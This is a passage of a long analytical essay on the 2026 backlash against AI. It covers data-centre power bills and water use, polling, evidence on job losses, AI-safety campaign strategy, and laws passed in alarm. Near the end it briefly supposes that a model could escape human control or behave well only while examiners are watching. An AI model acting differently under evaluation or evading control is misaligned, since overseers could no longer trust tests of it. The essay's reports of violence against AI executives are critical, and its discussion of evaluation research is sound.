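The reasoning reverses when capacity runs short. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 13 states from New Jersey to parts of Illinois, holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available in a future year. Every plant it accepts receives the same price, so extra demand raises the cost of all the capacity, not just the capacity added to meet it. Utility Dive (2026) reported that PJM's independent market monitor attributed 9 per cent of the wholesale price of power from January to July 2026, or $10.48 per megawatt-hour, to data centres. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9 a month if its supplier passed on the whole cost. The figure excludes any effect on the price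 of the electricity itself or on the cost of new power lines, so the real cost may be higher.

EPRI's study ends in 2024, and PJM's first expensive auction did not affect customers until June 2025, so the claim that data centres have raised bills is well supported for PJM's region, but nobody has shown it for the whole country. Press reports often miss the difference. Energy Connects' *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026) is about the wholesale cost of power, which rose from $77.78 to $136.53 per megawatt-hour between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. Household bills also cover local wires and other costs, so they would rise by a smaller percentage. The $10.48 that the monitor attributed to data centres is less than a fifth of the nearly $59 increase, although the periods do not match exactly.

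Some of these customers will be paying for electricity demand that is only forecast. Data centres accounted for $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of PJM's December 2025 auction, but about $6.2 billion of that was for centres that had not yet been built, according to Utility Dive. Payments under that auction begin in June 2027. If developers cancel some of those projects, households will have paid to keep power plants available for data centres that were never built.

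### The water figure in *Empire of AI*

The journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) described the fight over a data centre that Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, and said that the centre could need more than a thousand times as much water as the district's whole population used. That figure was wrong. Hao (2025) has explained that she took the residents' use from a government document that gave the amounts in litres, when the numbers were in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres.

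Dividing Cerrillos's water use by its population would have exposed the mistake. Its residents, who number about 88,000, used about 5.1 billion litres in 2019, or 159 litres each per day. The wrong unit reduced this to 0.16 litres, less than a glass of water for a day's drinking, washing and cooking. Hao accepts that she should have checked whether the document's numbers made sense.

Andy Masley, the critic of the "chatbot moral panic", who runs an effective altruism group in Washington, noticed the error. Hao thanked him publicly, and WIRED (2025) reported that he had spent months questioning common figures about AI and water. A correction that embarrasses the person making it deserves some trust, as Child Find's did. But Hao and Masley still disagree about the right number.

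Google had told the Chilean government that the centre could use 169 litres of drinking water a second, or 5.33 billion litres a year, which is 1.045 times what the residents used. Masley's *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* puts the ratio at 0.22, which is equivalent to 3 per cent of the water system that supplies the district, because data centres rarely draw their permitted maximum. Hao replies that nobody knows how far below the maximum an unbuilt centre would run, and that companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked a Spanish regional government to raise the water allowance of three data centres by 48 per cent. Hao's corrected sentence, which says the centre "could use" more water than the population, is accurate about the permit but likely to mislead a reader who takes it as a prediction.

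The claim therefore shrank by a factor of between one thousand and several thousand. Even so, a single data centre could need between 20% and slightly more than 100% of the amount of water that a town's residents use, which is a good reason for people in a dry region to object. The campaigners won without the exaggerated figure. In February 2024 a Chilean environmental court told Google to take climate change into account, and Google later said it would redesign the project with air cooling, which uses far less water.

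Hao also corrected a passage that confused withdrawing water with consuming it. A power station may take water from a river and return most of it, so that others can use it again. She had written in the book that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons a year worldwide by 2027, but the researchers she cited had estimated how much AI would withdraw. They expected only about a tenth of that to evaporate.

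American data centres account for a small share of the country's water consumption. Berkeley Lab estimated in 2024 that they had consumed 66 billion litres on site in 2023, and that producing their electricity had consumed about 800 billion more. Americans consume about 500 billion litres of fresh water a day, so on-site use was 0.04 per cent of national consumption, or about 0.5 per cent with electricity included. Masley's total, quoted by Willison in *The AI water issue is fake*, is 0.2 per cent.

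American golf courses apply about 5.7 billion litres of water a day, some thirty times what data centres consumed on site in 2023, yet golf courses are not put to referendums. Golf's water use, however, is spread over about 16,000 courses, which use 350,000 litres a day each on average. Google's permit in Cerrillos would have allowed it to draw 14.6 million litres a day, as much as forty courses, from one local system. Residents therefore have good reason to ask how a particular data centre will affect their own supply, even though the worry that AI is draining the country of water is mistaken.

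### How opposition grew

In March 2026, 71 per cent of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, including 48 per cent who opposed it strongly, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never exceeded 63 per cent since Gallup first asked about it in 2001.

The change has been fastest where pollsters have asked repeatedly. Marquette Law School (2026) asked registered voters in Wisconsin, where companies have proposed several large centres, whether the costs of data centres outweigh the benefits.

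| Costs outweigh benefits | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All registered voters | 55% | 70% |
| Democrats | 56% | 85% |
| Independents | 55% | 76% |
| Republicans | 53% | 55% |

The October question mentioned that Microsoft had dropped a Wisconsin project after local opposition, and the February question did not, but this is unlikely to explain a 15-point rise. The poll's director called the rise one of the most sudden shifts in 14 years of polling, according to Marquette Today's *Insight from the Marquette Law School Poll goes beyond election contests* (2026). The Center Square, a news service, reported that the share had reached 78 per cent by August. Marquette's national polling found a rise from 62 to 69 per cent between January and April.

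Concern in Wisconsin rose much faster than the harm over the winter, since the state did not gain enough new data centres in four months to change so many minds. But concern can also rise suddenly when people discover something late, and here they discovered that companies were planning to build more data centres. The best time to object to a data centre is before it opens, so alarm that rises ahead of the harm is weaker evidence of panic here than it was in the 1930s and 1940s, when states passed laws on "sexual psychopaths".

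Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance. The largest was a $24.7 billion campus of 37 buildings beside a Civil War battlefield in Virginia, according to Alberto's newsletter compilation, *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (2026). Alberto also warns against reading a popular figure from Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition, as a total for cancellations. The group counted $156 billion of projects that opponents "blocked or delayed" in 2025, which includes projects that may still open. By the summer of 2026, New York and Texas had paused permits for large centres, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

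In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, and only one town voted in favour of the centres, according to reports collected in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Such measures mostly reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the result does not show how a random town would vote. In ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), the Associated Press reported that campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and that 12 of the 34 winning candidates for governor supported bans or moratoriums, although data centres were not among most voters' top issues.

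### A stand-in for AI, or just a building?

Alberto, in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, calls data centres "the physical manifestation of an abstract anxiety toward the technology". On this view, data centres give people who are angry about chatbots, chief executives or the future something to vote against. *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water*, from the same newsletter, applies the idea to water. If this view is right, complaints about water and bills are partly pretexts, and answering them would win over few opponents.

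Marquette's poll gives this view some support. Asked to pick up to two important costs from a list of five, 52 per cent of Wisconsin voters chose water, but 45 per cent chose the statement that AI is not something we should develop, ahead of the 35 per cent who chose the cost of electricity. Among voters who thought AI was developing too quickly, 79 per cent said data centres cost more than they were worth, compared with 45 per cent of other voters. Voters who had heard nothing at all about data centres could not have been reacting to the details, yet 73 per cent of them took the same view, almost exactly the share among those who had heard a lot. The party figures also suggest that something besides water influenced opinion, because Democrats and Republicans rely on the same water supplies.

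The national polls support a more literal reading, that opponents object mainly to the data centres themselves. When Gallup asked opponents to give reasons in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, about a fifth the local quality of life, and a similar share economic costs such as higher bills. Concerns about AI itself made up most of the small remainder. A list can suggest a reason that people would not have thought of, which may be why respondents in Wisconsin cited AI so much more often. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to local data centres rose sharply, but views of AI as a whole did not worsen. People who used AI constantly also opposed a local data centre almost as often as people who never used it, at 60 and 64 per cent, even though they were far more hopeful about AI. If people saw a data centre mainly as a symbol of AI, its opponents should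 be concentrated among those who dislike AI.

Many complaints are also too specific to be symbolic. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) quotes a Texas organiser on rural voters who saw their schools close while the state gave data centres a tax exemption worth a projected $3.3 billion. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) links the votes to years of campaigning by Black environmental groups against pollution. Luccioni and LaCroix see a moral panic over AI in general, but describe the resistance to data centres as a reaction to real strain. They cite xAI's first large data centre, whose gas turbines led to protests and legal action over air pollution.

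Literal complaints can still be mistaken. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centres help pay for the schools and keep property taxes down, yet Alberto's compilation includes a 2026 poll in which 51 per cent of residents thought the centres were making their tax bills worse. Critics of the opposition also make weak arguments. In *Plethora of polls show ‘emotional response to arguments,’ says Port mayor*, published by the Badger Institute, a conservative Wisconsin think tank, Mayor Neitzke of Port Washington compares opponents to the farriers who lost their livelihoods when Henry Ford built cars on an assembly line. Because the farriers did lose their livelihoods, the comparison shows that the complaint may be useless but doesn't show that it is unfounded.

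Both explanations are probably true of different people, and the literal one seems to account for more of the national opposition. The distinction matters most in choosing a remedy. A town that refuses a data centre protects its own water, land and quiet, but if it is on PJM's grid it does little to limit its electricity bills, because a centre built two states away raises the same auction price. Developers can also move a short distance. When Tucson's council unanimously rejected a data centre in 2025, the developer sought permission from the surrounding county. Rules that make data centres pay for the capacity and power lines they need would do more to limit bills, and would let a town that wants the tax revenue accept one. Maryland has adopted such a rule for grid upgrades.

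### Fewer jobs in twenty years

Alarm about jobs mostly concerns the future. McClain and Park report that 71 per cent of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64 per cent in 2024, while 5 per cent expect more. Respondents were not asked how many fewer, so those who expect a slight decline give the same answer as those who expect mass unemployment. When Pew asked AI experts the same question in 2024, 39 per cent expected fewer jobs. Some industry forecasts are far more alarming. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent.

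The best evidence of harm so far concerns young workers. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford studied the records of ADP, the largest American payroll company, from late 2022 onwards, when ChatGPT appeared. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 16 per cent relative to the least exposed ones. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The researchers think AI can replace what people learn from textbooks more easily than what they learn from experience.

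Software companies also had other reasons to hire less at the time. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a change in American tax law made programmers more expensive to employ. The Stanford team compared workers within the same firm and found a similar pattern when they left out technology companies, which partly answers the objection that these other factors explain the decline. It does not explain why junior hiring began to weaken so soon after ChatGPT's release, when few firms had reorganised any work around it.

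Studies of whole workforces have found almost no effect from AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official pay and hours records. Two years after ChatGPT's release, using chatbots had almost no effect on either, and the data ruled out an average effect larger than about 1 per cent. Yale's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States was changing only slightly faster than it had when the internet arrived. In March 2026 Anthropic, whose chief executive's statements had suggested a large effect, found no general rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but tentative signs that firms were hiring fewer young people into those occupations.

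These results are compatible. Suppose one American worker in fifty is both under 26 and in a highly exposed occupation. If employment in that group fell by 16 per cent, total employment would fall by about 0.3 per cent, which is hard to detect amid other economic changes. A 23-year-old programmer may therefore be right to be alarmed even if the average worker has not yet been affected. The polls are consistent with this. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent in two years, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 rose by three points.

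Productivity is a useful check, because if software is doing people's jobs, each remaining worker should produce more. In a call centre that gave some of its 5,000 agents an AI assistant, those agents resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour, and new recruits gained most. The Danish workers reported saving only about 3 per cent of their time. Luccioni and LaCroix cite an experiment in which experienced programmers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster and were 19 per cent slower. That result is out of date. The experiment tested tools from early 2025, and a year later METR, which ran it, said that programmers seemed to be faster with AI, but that a fair comparison had become difficult because so many refused to work without it.

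None of this leads directly to a number of lost jobs. If AI halves the cost of writing software, customers may want more than twice as much of it, and firms may hire. Weavers' employment grew for decades after spinning machines made yarn cheaper, until machines could weave as well. The effect on jobs depends on whether demand grows faster than output per worker, which nobody can currently forecast for a whole economy.

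### Layoffs that cite AI

Newspapers usually take their figures for jobs lost to AI from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs and counts the job cuts that American employers announce, with the reasons they give. In 2025 employers cited AI for about 55,000 cuts, less than 5 per cent of the 1.2 million that the firm counted. Luccioni and LaCroix put the number attributed to AI in 2026 at more than 100,000 by the autumn.

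American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million workers every month, in good years and bad. The hundred thousand job cuts for which employers cited AI over ten months are a large number, but they make up only about 0.6 per cent of all layoffs and dismissals in that period.

The count of job cuts attributed to AI overstates its effect when employers have other reasons for the cuts. An executive who hired too many people, or whose sales have fallen, may prefer to tell shareholders that AI is making the company more efficient. Some firms cut staff to pay for chips and data centres, so AI is the cause, but no program is doing the dismissed workers' jobs. Others cut staff in the hope that AI will do the work later, and sometimes it does not. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, but a year later it was recruiting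 people again because the quality of service had suffered. Companies may also not carry out the cuts they announce in full.

But the count also misses most of the ways AI could reduce employment. Firms can cut jobs without laying anyone off by no longer recruiting graduates or by leaving posts empty when people retire. The fall that the Stanford team found could have happened entirely in this way. Layoff announcements also leave out freelancers, although one of the earliest measured effects was on them. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers on a large online platform who did writing and similar work won about 2 per cent fewer contracts and earned about 5 per cent less a month. Luccioni and LaCroix describe illustrators and costume designers who report that some of their work has disappeared.

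Employers can also have reasons not to attribute layoffs to AI. Since March 2025 New York has asked firms that give notice of mass layoffs to tick a box if automation or AI is a cause, and for many months none did. Companies told investors that AI was transforming their work but reported no AI-related layoffs to the state. Both claims were easy to make, so neither the announcements nor the unticked boxes are a reliable measure of job losses. Researchers can learn more from payroll records, which show whom firms employ.

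Some studies judge these layoffs by the company's share price. Luccioni and LaCroix cite one in which 56 per cent of firms that announced cuts saw their share price fall over the following months. That is close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, and share prices can't be used to tell whether AI had replaced the workers.

Job losses to AI have so far drawn more attention for their size than earlier job losses did. Economists estimate that competition from Chinese imports eliminated about two million American jobs between 1999 and 2011, yet for most of that time the losses were a minor political issue. The contrast suggests that Americans worried too little then, rather than too much now. The losses to imports were concentrated in towns that made furniture, clothes or toys, and many of those towns had still not recovered a decade later. Economists had looked at the national average and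 assumed that dismissed workers would move to new jobs.

The alarm is therefore warranted for people starting out in exposed occupations. For everyone else it is reasonable as a forecast, provided that nobody presents it as something that has already happened. In November 2025 two American senators, one from each party, introduced a bill that would require large companies to tell the government how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled because of it. Counting unfilled positions suits the evidence, because layoff figures alone would miss the young people who were never hired. But companies would still decide for themselves what to attribute to AI, as they do on New York's form.

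## What campaigners for AI safety can do with public anger

People whose main fear is catastrophic risk spent years looking for an audience. By the autumn of 2026 they had a large and angry one, but most of it was angry about something else. The towns that voted against data centres in November were worried about water, noise and bills, and the parents suing chatbot companies are suing over harm to their own children. People who believe that AI could kill everyone can join this backlash, stay out of it, or try to direct it towards catastrophic risk.

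The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that rich technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade urging elite institutions to take the risk of extinction seriously. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* calls this "an inside game". More recently, some groups have turned to the public. ControlAI, a campaign group, sponsored an episode of the science channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Street protests have stayed small. A march on Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Its organiser said he had not tried for a large crowd but wanted a demand that people inside the companies could support.

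### Join, keep apart or steer

The case for joining forces with the angry public is mostly about power. Alex McCoy builds left-wing alliances for Humans First, an anti-AI group. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he argues that safety advocates will never be able to counter the industry's money unless they ally with people who can bring votes. He says Congress will pass some AI legislation in any case, and the people who take part will shape it.

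*AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws the same lesson from California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models publish safety plans, submit to yearly outside audits and keep a way of shutting a model down. The companies fought the bill, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. The post questions what moderation has gained if companies would not accept even that. Moderation did gain something a year later, when the same governor signed a narrower law that makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The post argues more convincingly that both camps worry about wealth and power concentrated in a few companies, which gives them something to ask for together. It describes a coalition in Pittsburgh whose members include a student effective altruism group, a Democratic club and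 two unions of about a thousand members each.

*Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, posted on the forum LessWrong, is more open about the compromise involved. Its author does not think a moratorium on data centres is good policy, but would tolerate parts of one in return for a stake in the alliance. Bernie Sanders has tried to write that alliance into law with a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he announced in March with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. It would halt construction until Congress passes safeguards against the dangers of AI. Its findings open with warnings of catastrophe rather than concerns about water or utility bills.

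Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) makes the fullest case for keeping AI safety work apart from popular anger. He argues that useful safety policy keeps changing with the technology, while a popular movement keeps its founding demand. A movement founded on halting AI at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would now have an outdated demand. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they could measure their progress by road deaths, but nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling. He therefore expects causes with simpler demands to take the movement over. He also fears that a movement would weaken existing support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike out a ban on state AI laws, partly because the opposition looked spontaneous, and he thinks politicians would discount such opposition if safety donors had organised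 it. He would prefer narrow groups with their own constituencies, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child abuse images.

Leicht's prediction about suspicion came true a year later, when Pirate Wires alleged that a public relations firm was behind Jacob Coxon's interviews. The allegation did not visibly hurt the campaigns against data centres, but those belonged to local residents, which fits his argument.

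Masley, who worries about advanced AI, objects to this particular alliance. He argues that refusing a data centre in one place usually moves it to another, and that the backlash has not yet blocked any of the dozen or so campuses where companies train their most capable models. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by five to ten hours. False claims about water also encourage people to see AI as a wasteful toy, and people who see it that way are unlikely to fear it as a powerful machine. He also worries that voters will regard a moratorium as the tough position and see no need for rules on the models themselves, though he says this is a guess. He would reconsider if the backlash led to a national moratorium with strict export controls.

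Campaigners can steer public anger by starting with harms that people already feel, then moving on to other risks. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a technology founder new to the field, relies on a trial that the British group Social Change Lab ran in 2026 with 3,467 adults. Each participant read about one kind of AI harm and then reported how willing they were to act. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58 and extinction 14. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, who were moved most by those about jobs and children. The most effective message differed between the two studies, but extinction came last in both. The founder adds that PauseAI's largest protest drew about 300 people, while a Pennsylvania petition against one data centre collected 1,800 signatures. That comparison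 is unfair because signing a petition takes far less time than joining a march.

The post's model is Britain's Online Safety Act, which grew out of the death of Molly Russell, a fourteen-year-old who had seen a lot of material about self-harm online. A coroner's finding shifted attention from bad content to the design of the platforms, and the resulting law covers far more than the case that began it. The post concludes that the public should make an issue impossible to ignore and that experts should draft the rules.

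This assumes that campaigners can direct public anger where they want. Annenberg's surveys give little sign that one concern leads to the next unaided, since opposition to local data centres did not spread to AI as a whole. Others are also trying to direct that anger. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) likewise calls the data centre fight a starting point, but for taxes on AI computing, limits on corporate power and publicly run AI. It describes the concentration of wealth and power in technology companies as the greatest existential risk. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that climate campaigners share the aim of limiting warming, though they disagree about nearly everything else, while striking screenwriters, residents near data centres and researchers who fear superintelligence have no such common aim.

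Campaigners can steer public anger toward immediate harms and still talk about the risk of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings of extinction did not make people care less about immediate harms.

### Cohen's "good" moral panics

Stanley Cohen made moral panics famous by exposing the one over the Mods and Rockers, but he later wondered whether they could be useful. In *Moral panics as cultural politics*, the introduction to the third edition of his book, Cohen (2002) suggested that people might deliberately recreate what had made that panic so successful, including exaggeration. The purpose would be to "overcome the barriers of denial, passivity and indifference" that keep people from acknowledging cruelty and suffering.

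Rohloff (2013), in *Moral panics as civilising and decivilising processes*, applied the concept of moral panic to climate change. She had dropped overreaction from her definition, so the label did not imply that the danger was small. She suggested that campaigns for greener living might speed up a long historical movement towards self-restraint, much as the temperance movement did with drink.

She did not think good intentions made a panic safe. An ill-informed panic can produce more denial, because frightened people may feel helpless and stop listening. It can also turn judgements about behaviour into judgements about people. She argued that campaigners who speak of "eco-criminals" find it easier to stop seeing their opponents as people like themselves, as a few environmental and animal rights activists already had. Opponents can use the same method. *New “Folk Devils,” Denials and Climate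 Change* (Brisman and South, 2015) argues that organised deniers of climate science tried to make folk devils of the scientists. The AI debate has possible folk devils on both sides: the chief executives accused of gambling with humanity and the "doomers" accused of inspiring violence.

When campaigners exaggerate in a good cause, listeners come to discount honest warnings even more. The best defence of exaggeration is that people already discount warnings. If listeners halve whatever they hear, a campaigner who believes the risk is 5 per cent must say 10 to be understood correctly. But once listeners learn that campaigners double their figures, they will halve them again, and an honest campaigner who says 5 per cent will leave them believing 1.25.

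The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the temptation in 1989. He said that scientists who wanted public support had to offer frightening scenarios and say little about their doubts. Each had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that meant being both. Critics have quoted the passage ever since as proof that climate scientists lie, often leaving out his hope that they would be both.

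Masley also argues that tricking people into agreement would have been a poor plan for a physicist who foresaw nuclear weapons in the 1930s. Nobody yet knew which policy was right, and the physicist would have needed other people to be free to point out mistakes. The same is true of anyone now proposing a policy for superintelligence. These objections rule out saying what one believes to be false, but not vivid language or a true story about one victim. An advocate who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that everyone will die has little need to lie.

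### What alarm can cost

Weather forecasting offers some direct evidence on false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that American tornadoes killed more people in places where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A rise of one standard deviation in the false alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. But a later survey in the south-eastern states found that the actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter, so the effect is probably real but inconsistent. In AI, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, but sceptics still bring it up when a company calls a model dangerous.

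Attention also fades after warranted alarms. The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in 1972, with the environment as his main example. A problem exists for years while only experts care. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that the problem can be solved. They gradually learn how much they would have to give up to solve it, and that some of them benefit from what causes it. They grow bored or discouraged, and another issue takes its place. Downs did not think the effort was wasted, because the agencies and programmes set up at the height of public concern usually outlive it.

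General unease about AI has not followed the cycle so far, because the share of Americans who report it in Pew's surveys has barely changed from about half since 2023. Interest in a single event, such as Coxon's resignation, probably will follow it. Campaigners who expect that interest to fade should seek something lasting, such as an inspectorate or a duty to report, while people are still paying attention.

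Climate change also shows how opinion can split when a danger becomes one party's cause. In the late 1990s Gallup found that about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, warns that AI regulation could become partisan in the same way. Its author shares Sanders's concern about extinction, but expects opponents to use his bill as proof that AI regulation is left-wing environmentalism under another name.

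The evidence on whether opposition to AI is dividing along party lines is mixed. In Wisconsin, Democrats turned against data centres over the winter far more than Republicans did. This shift came before the bill appeared, although Sanders had been calling for a moratorium since December. Yet voters of both parties rejected data centres in November, and similar shares of both told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a priority. Humans First seeks support from both sides. Besides McCoy, it has recruited Amy Kremer, a former leader of the conservative Tea Party movement, as its chair, according to the Miami Herald. The Center for AI Safety, from which the group grew, evidently thought the right was still worth recruiting.

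Violence is the most serious danger of public anger. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a twenty-year-old man who had reportedly written online about extinction and posted 34 messages in a public chat group run by PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack without reservation, while strangers on Reddit and Instagram joked about it approvingly. That spring someone also shot at the house of an Indianapolis councillor who had voted for a data centre, and the attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71*.

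Such attacks are wrong whatever they achieve. Research on whether they also hurt the cause has mainly covered climate and animal rights protests. Researchers agree that the group doing the damage loses support. In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found in six experiments that blocking roads or vandalising property lowered support for the movements that did it, mostly because participants could no longer identify with the movements.

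Researchers disagree about whether extreme tactics by one group reduce support for moderate groups in the same movement. One theory holds that an extreme wing, or radical flank, makes everyone else look reasonable by comparison. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this with 2,772 people, who read about two groups in the same movement, one of which used either peaceful or extreme tactics. The moderate group won slightly more support when the other group was extreme. The gain was about 0.14 of a standard deviation in both experiments, which would move a typical reader from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. In the first experiment, the extreme group lost almost a full point of support and the moderates gained a quarter of a point. Extreme tactics produced the gain, while extreme aims had hardly any effect.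 Simpson and colleagues warn that reading about both groups within minutes favours a contrast, whereas outside the experiment people might remember only that the movement once threw blood at delivery trucks.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a larger test, with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, that found no gain for moderates. Support for the activists, willingness to join the movement and support for climate policies all fell, and fell further when the protest was more extreme. By contrast, the researcher Nylund reports in Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) that British and Australian participants turned against the activists but not against climate action, and the German political scientist Joly found much the same for protesters who obstruct traffic.

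In the most realistic test, Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* compared 2,573 Britons who had each read a real press article about a disruptive protest with 649 who had not. The readers were more likely to mention the environment as an issue, and the other effects were mostly favourable. This may be because real reports contain more information about the cause than an invented paragraph does. But participants answered immediately, so the study doesn't show whether the effects lasted, and attention is the easiest thing for a protest to gain.

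Disruption is therefore fairly certain to hurt those who do it, but its effect on everyone else is unclear. Nobody has run these experiments on AI, and a petrol bomb at a family's house is far worse than a blocked road. Any benefit to moderates also depends on the public telling the groups apart. Leicht doubts that it would, since safety organisations share donors and few people know the differences between them. The Center for AI Safety seems to have had this risk in mind when it parted with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, over a podcast in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the remark.

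Attacks also give governments a reason to watch peaceful critics. *You can't trust violence*, written by a safety advocate after the attack on Altman's house, predicted that attacks would be used to justify crackdowns. By July, Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren’t Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026) was objecting to American intelligence documents about "anti-tech violent extremist activity" against data centres, which it saw as a way to silence protest. The shots in Indianapolis show that the threat is real, but they are not evidence that the thousands of people who sign petitions are dangerous.

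### Two laws made in alarm

In May 1991, after several other serious dog attacks in Britain, a pit bull terrier mauled six-year-old Rukhsana Khan in Bradford. The home secretary announced a ban within days. The House of Commons took the Dangerous Dogs Act through all its stages in a single day in June, and it became law on 25 July. The act banned the breeding and sale of pit bulls and a few other fighting types, and at first left courts little choice but to have illegally kept dogs destroyed.

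The attacks were real, but the list of banned types was a poor remedy. It identified dogs by their looks, so owners and police argued in court over the measurements of mongrels. Most dogs that bite were never on it. The RSPCA, an animal welfare charity, counted 30 deaths from dog attacks in the first 25 years, 21 of them involving legal types. Hospital admissions for bites in England rose from about 4,100 a year to 7,200 between 2005 and 2015, though better recording may explain some of the rise. In 1997 Parliament gave courts more discretion, and in 2023 the government added another type, the XL Bully, after a new run of deaths. Another clause of the act, which punishes the owner of any dog that is dangerously out of control in public, has caused less trouble and is much closer to addressing the cause of attacks.

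The American drug law of 1962 also followed an alarm about children. Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957, caused severe limb defects in more than 10,000 babies whose mothers had taken it. It never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety. But the manufacturer had given doctors millions of tablets for experimental use. The *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story on 15 July 1962, and President Kennedy signed the new law on 10 October. It required companies to prove with controlled studies that a drug worked before selling it, and to obtain the consent of patients in trials.

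The drug law had more preparation behind it than the dogs act, though both passed quickly after their scandals, in about twelve weeks and ten. Senator Estes Kefauver, who had questioned the comic book publishers in 1954, had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959 and had a bill waiting. The FDA already had reviewers and the power to refuse unsafe drugs, which Congress had granted in 1938 after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people. The drug law also set a test that any future drug would have to pass, whereas the dogs act singled out dogs by their appearance.

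The drug law was not a perfect fit either. Thalidomide worked well as a sedative, so a rule about effectiveness would not have stopped it, though the rules on trials and consent did address what had happened in America. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year had more than halved, though the law may not explain all of the fall. Kefauver also lost the part he cared about most, which would have lowered prices by weakening patents. Public anger over thalidomide helped pass the safety clauses but not the rest. Campaigners who hope to steer anger over chatbots may likewise win safety rules for chatbots but lose clauses about extinction.

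### Which demands about AI fit their cause

Like the list of dogs, a national moratorium on data centres targets the most visible thing connected with the danger. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* points out that when Singapore paused new centres between 2019 and 2022, companies went on building elsewhere in the region. Refusing data centres is a good way to protect a town's water but a poor way to prevent catastrophe unless other countries join in. Sanders's supporters can reply that his pause is meant to put pressure on Congress, since it would end once Congress had passed proper safeguards. That still leaves the question of what the safeguards should be.

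Bans on companion chatbots for minors would not have covered the adults who died, while the European ban on nudification apps closely fits the harm it targets. The nearest equivalent to the drug law would be a rule requiring developers to satisfy an independent examiner before releasing a powerful model. Most Americans say they support a rule like this, and it would apply to models that nobody has built yet. It would be hard to apply because there is no agreed test for whether a model would escape human control, and a model might behave well only while examiners were watching. In 1962, by contrast, doctors already knew how to run a controlled trial. Research on tests for AI models is therefore also a way to prepare politically for such a rule.

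Waging Nonviolence (2025) similarly argues that a shocking event mostly amplifies movements that already exist. Kefauver had a bill ready when the thalidomide story broke, whereas the British home secretary had only a few days to draft one. Safety groups that expect an AI disaster would do well to finish their draft bills, and have opponents criticise them, before it happens.

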